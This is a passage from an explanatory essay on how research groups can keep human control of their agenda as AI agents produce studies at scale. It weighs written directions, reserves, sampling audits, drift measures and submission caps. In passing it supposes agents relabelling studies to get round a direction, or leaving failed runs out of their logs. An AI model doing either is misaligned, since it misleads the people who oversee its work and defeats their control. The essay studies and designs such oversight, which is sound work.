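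People may also choose badly. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is a good reason to distrust human forecasts, but not to stop people from assigning directions, because these researchers assigned a wide range and benefited from it. A reserve also limits the damage. If a group sets aside a quarter of its computing power and every question people choose for it proves useless, the group loses a quarter of its output. It can then judge how bad the choices were by comparing them with the results from the other three quarters.

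### When rotation becomes ceremonial

A group can rotate directions on schedule and still leave the agents in charge of the agenda. This happens most easily when a direction is as broad as "understand why street trees die". A narrower direction, such as "find out what happens to roots before the leaves show damage", would rule out a year spent on satellite images but still leave room for dozens of studies. One way to check a direction is to ask which of last month's projects it would have ruled out.

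Rotation also fails if the monthly plan names a new direction but the funding doesn't change. Agents that start by studying roots may return to canopies within weeks, as the August teams returned to one family of methods, so someone has to keep counting the projects in each direction after work begins.

The people who choose research directions need enough time and authority to change what the agents work on. If a new head of research arrives every two months, each one will probably approve the agents' current plan because they don't have time to form another. The agents' plan will probably also continue if the head can suggest directions but can't stop a project.

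A reserve is the easiest of these arrangements to lose without noticing. In Research City, unspent credit returns to the common pool. This is sensible in most cases, but a laboratory whose members were too busy to write questions in March would lose their share to the agents in April. Holding the credit until somebody has a question would leave some computers idle, and a group that can't tolerate that will find it hard to keep a reserve.

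## What each safeguard costs as output grows

Members who are too busy in March to write their own questions have no time left, and all four safeguards require that same time.

### A budget of 600 hours

Suppose six people can each spend 100 hours a month choosing, reading and checking research, which gives them a human attention budget of 600 hours a month. They want to apply every safeguard in full, so they write the directions, read each registration and run log, and investigate whenever a second model fails to replicate a result. Agents run the replications cheaply, so only the disagreements take human time. The hours per task in this table are invented and probably too low.

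| Task | Hours each | 20 studies a month | 2,000 studies | 200,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing five directions, each with a decision rule | 8 per direction | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reading registrations | 0.25 per study | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Reading run logs | 2 per study | 40 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Settling failed replications (one study in ten) | 6 per failure | 12 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Total | | 97 | 5,740 | 570,040 |

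The hours in the first row grow with the number of directions, and those in the other three rows grow with the number of studies. Those three rows total 2.85 hours per study, so the group can keep up with about 196 studies a month. More generous assumptions raise that limit, but not enough to keep up with the agents' output.

| Change in assumptions | Studies the group can check each month |
|---|---|
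| None | 196 |
| Three replications in ten fail | 138 |
| Twelve people instead of six | 407 |
| Nobody reads the logs | 659 |
| Every check takes a tenth of the time | 1,965 |

With 200,000 studies, the group would have ten seconds for each.

Choosing directions takes a constant 40 hours only if people accept coarser choices as output grows. Five directions cover four studies each when agents produce 20, and 40,000 each when they produce 200,000. People still decide the broad aim, but the agents make far more of the choices within it. Setting one direction for every hundred studies would require 2,000 directions and 16,000 hours at the highest volume.

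### How far checking has fallen behind

Real checks can take much longer than 2.85 hours. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving ordinary coding agents a scope, such as a whole field of optimisation theory, but no scientific ideas, and telling them to make progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programmes of experiments. If a full review took three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days to review all 53. At that rate, the group with 600 hours could review 25 items a month. The agents' subscriptions cost $800 a month, although the same usage would have cost over $15,000 in the first four weeks at metered prices.

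Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they hadn't checked most of the work. The agents had corrected some serious errors themselves. At one point they reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the count in the final draft was 203.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. In one example, a Stanford researcher chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and the company's Co-Scientist agent chose three. All five still had to be tested on human liver cells, where two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of the researcher's did. Mathematics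 is partly an exception because a computer can check a formal proof. In most other disciplines, the essay says, the gap between producing ideas and testing them is widening, and automated laboratories can't make cells grow faster.

Google DeepMind develops such agents and would benefit from the public spending it recommends on agent access and laboratories, but its account of the bottleneck agrees with what Gusev and Bernal Neira experienced. In its essay, Google DeepMind also asks how national funders should respond if agents propose the top hypotheses for an entire field, each with an expensive plan to test it. Laboratory time would then be scarce, and an agent's ranking could determine who gets it.

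Journals and conferences are already short of people to assess submissions. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, the submission system Dahl manages, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Between 2022 and 2025, editors' rejections without review grew by 72%, while their total decisions grew by 43%. Submissions to the machine learning conference NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Another machine learning conference, ICLR (2026), received 19,525 valid submissions, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. Its organisers concluded that people alone could not reliably identify the bad reviews, so they used software to flag those likely to be AI-written.

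The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. According to Avasthi (2026), that was twice the number two years earlier, and submissions in its AI category had grown more than sixfold. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's moderators were struggling to keep up.

AI may be responsible for less of this growth than the totals suggest. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, paulgp found that growth in working papers had sped up far less than a deluge would imply. Machine learning papers grew by 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. That is hard to reconcile with a sixfold rise in the AI category, though the two figures may cover different papers and months. The cause makes little difference to reviewers, because a paper takes the same hours to read whoever wrote it.

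### What a random sample can find

The group can check a random sample instead of everything. If a share *f* of studies is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one faulty study is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of studies faulty and a sample of 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. The total number of studies doesn't appear in the formula, so checking 60 studies, which takes 171 hours, works about as well for 200,000 studies as for 2,000.

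If all 60 sampled studies are sound, the group can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below 4.9%. That still allows about 9,700 faulty studies out of 200,000.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a single decisive mistake. If one bad study among 2,000 would lead the group to a disastrous conclusion, a random sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it. To raise that to 95%, the group would have to check 1,900 studies. It is better to have whoever makes a major decision name the studies it depends on, and then check all of those. For four decisions a month that depend on five studies each, the checking would take 57 hours a month. This can miss a mistake in an unnamed study that a named one relies on, so the reader has to follow at least the most important references.

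The 95% figure also depends on readers noticing the fault whenever they read a faulty study. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. If the group's readers catch one fault in three, a sample of 60 studies reveals a fault 64% of the time. To get back to 95%, they would have to read about 180 studies, which would take 513 hours, nearly the whole budget.

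Gusev and Bernal Neira propose a different use of sampling, in which agents would review every claim and experts would check a random sample of those the agents accepted. The experts would publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. A field could let agents judge a kind of result once audits showed that they did so no worse than people, and return the work to people if a later audit went badly.

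Expert audits seem a sound way to judge how far to trust agent reviewers, but the estimates will be rough. If experts find three errors in 60 claims, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 14%. Pooling several months of audits would narrow that range only if the models stayed the same throughout.

An audit of accepted claims also misses anything the agents wrongly rejected. The soil projects that the street-tree laboratory's agents stopped would never have entered the sample. A group that wants to protect its research direction should therefore also sample stopped runs and rejected proposals.

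### Sampling for drift

Almost any random sample of studies contains evidence of agenda capture, because capture usually shows up across hundreds of studies, whereas a decisive error is in only one. Suppose the street-tree laboratory has grown to 2,000 studies a month, and the share about soil has fallen from the agreed two thirds to one third. A random sample of 60 would contain about 20 soil studies instead of about 40. The margin of error is 12 percentage points, so chance would very rarely hide a fall of that size.

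A fall from 67% to 60% could easily go unnoticed in the same sample. But a person can tell which research direction a study belongs to in about a minute, while checking whether the study is right takes nearly three hours. People could sort 1,000 studies in 17 hours, which would cut the margin of error to three points. If the log records each study's direction, a script can count all of them, and people only need to check the labels on a sample.

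Some capture happens in a single step. One agent-written summary might persuade a funder to redirect a year's budget, and a random sample would probably miss that summary. Later samples would show the change in what the group studied, but by then the money would be committed.

Measures of a whole body of work, or portfolio measures, would have exposed the laboratory's original drift at twelve projects a month:

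| Measure | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil's share of funded projects (target 67%) | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Soil's share of proposed next steps | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Effective number of directions | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The next steps gave a warning in the first month, while funding was still exactly on target. The effective number of directions, calculated from the Shannon entropy, would be 2 if soil and canopy had equal shares. It didn't change in the second month because soil and canopy had swapped shares. A group that tracked only the variety of its work would have missed the reversal.

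Project counts can also mislead when projects differ in size, so the group should compare shares of money and computing power with its plan too. It could record how many questions people wrote before seeing the agents' list, and how often members rejected the agents' first choice. The rejection rate is ambiguous, since members may accept a first choice because it is good.

A small experiment can help show whether a laboratory's members weigh the agents' proposals or just take the first one listed. The laboratory hides the agents' scores and shows the proposals in random order. If members pick one project from each of 60 lists of five and order doesn't affect them, they should choose the top proposal about 12 times. If they choose it 30 times, they are often picking it because it comes first. The test takes almost no time, but it can't detect the influence of questions that the agents left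 off the lists.

### Limits on volume

A funder or conference can also limit how much people have to read by capping submissions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, did this after it had evidence that AI tools had enabled individual lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). From the deadline of 25 September 2025, it accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year. It also stopped considering applications that AI had substantially developed to be the applicant's original ideas.

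NIH's cap of six applications per person per year prevents one person from flooding reviewers, but it does little to limit a general rise in applications. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If the typical applicant submits one or two a year, total applications could more than triple without anyone exceeding the cap. No figures on the cap's effect seem to be public.

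A cap also makes a scientist with 40 AI-drafted proposals choose six. That could bring a person's judgement back into the process, or the scientist could ask the same agent to rank the proposals. NIH can't tell which happened from the six applications it receives.

People can sometimes get around a cap by changing whose name is on the work. In June 2026, NIH asked for comments on a separate proposal to limit how many grants one researcher could lead at once, and received nearly 3,300 responses. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports fears that researchers would hand over formal leadership of a project while keeping control of it, or merge their work into fewer, larger applications. These were predictions about a rule NIH had not adopted. If a laboratory's agents had a limit on the number of studies, the laboratory could similarly merge ten studies into one.

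Conferences have tried similar limits. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* limits each author to 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. It also allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026 and were accepted at about half the usual rate. The organisers admit that this second limit gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or give away their names as co-authors. ICML, another machine learning conference, has acted against "thinly sliced contributions", where authors submit many papers with small variations on one theme.

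In October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time, counting those it rejected. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. This objection is strong when a rule delays good work merely because its author is productive, but weaker for decisions about what to study next, where human time is meant to be the limit.

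Charging for submissions discourages volume without forbidding it. Under the *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the organisers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference, charged $100 per submission, waived the fee if none of a paper's authors appeared on another submission, and promised to spend the proceeds on supporting reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a machine can produce a conference paper for about two dollars, so the fee could make an extra paper about fifty times more expensive. However, the fee might burden a student with two good papers, while barely affecting a rich company.

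A quota on computing power takes effect before agents have produced anything. Gusev and Bernal Neira had one by accident because their subscriptions capped usage. By their estimate, the runs spent most of their time waiting for the caps to reset. The caps also kept the agents from writing up every result, so the two researchers had to decide which topics should become papers. They relied on the agents' own lists and recommendations, which meant the agents still shaped the choice. To keep that choice for itself, a group would have to pair its quota with directions or questions that people had written beforehand.

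### How the safeguards combine

Written directions and logs depend on each other. Agents can ignore a direction if nobody counts their runs, and the count is of little use unless people have set a target to compare it with. Sampling also depends on the log, because people can sample only the runs it lists. If agents leave out failed runs, people can't learn anything about them from 60 sound studies. A decision rule needs the log too, so that readers can see how many estimates the agent tried before it found one that satisfied the rule. People can then use replication results to decide which log entries to open first.

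Other pairs of safeguards share a weakness. Analysis plans and replication both apply to studies already chosen, so a group that uses only these two can lose its agenda as easily as one that uses neither. An agent that summarises the log and a second model that replicates the results may overlook the same mistake. Human-written questions and rotation both depend on people having ideas of their own, and both fail if they have read only the agents' reports.

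A minimal set for the group with 600 hours could look like this:

| Task | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Write five directions, each with a decision rule | 40 |
| Write ten questions for a reserved quarter of the computing power | 20 |
| Spend an hour together on a table of runs started, stopped and finished in each direction | 6 |
| Check 60 random studies, including stopped ones | 171 |
| Check the 20 studies that major decisions depend on | 57 |
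| Total | 294 |

The platform would record the runs automatically, and another developer's model would try to replicate the 80 studies that people check. None of these tasks takes more hours as output grows. The first three tasks, which protect the choice of direction, take 66 hours, or 11% of the budget. Most of the rest goes to checking whether results are true. If readers catch only one fault in three and the group enlarges its sample to compensate, the total rises to 636 hours, which exceeds its budget. The group would then have to accept a weaker guarantee of accuracy, but it would still have enough time to protect its choice of direction.

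### Delay and non-compliance

Safeguards slow research down. At 2,000 studies a month, the group would need ten months to check one month's output in full. Checking only a sample avoids that queue, but agents that finish a study in an afternoon may still wait weeks for people to agree on a new direction. In medicine, people could die because of such a delay. The group can avoid some of the wait by writing next month's directions while agents work on this month's. Gusev and Bernal Neira would accept delay where a result could do serious or irreversible harm, but see no reason to hold agents back in fields such as mathematics.

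The minimal set may also preserve too little human control. At 200,000 studies a month, people would write five directions and ten questions, and agents would choose nearly everything else. Someone who thinks scientists should choose their own hypotheses would still call this capture, though better documented. But people would still control how much effort goes to each broad aim, and they could lose that control without the set. Agents might weaken even that control by labelling canopy studies as root studies, on the grounds that healthy leaves depend on roots. People checking the sample would have to look for such labels.

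The hardest problem is that rules restrain only those who follow them. A laboratory that devotes half its attention to safeguards may publish less than a rival that ignores them, and employers and funders who count papers will favour the rival. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that nobody can control how fast agents produce research, because anyone with access to current models can run them. They think journals, regulators and engineers have a better chance of controlling which results people rely on. A funder could likewise require a log and written directions before it renewed a grant, but that would not constrain an AI company that pays for its own research.

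A laboratory that wants to know why trees die has a selfish reason to comply, since it gains nothing from drifting into satellite imaging. But complying protects only its own agenda. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that "whoever chooses the problems sets the agenda of a field", and they think model developers are the most likely to run agents across whole fields first. The laboratory's members would then write their five directions after reading a literature whose problems somebody else's agents had largely chosen.
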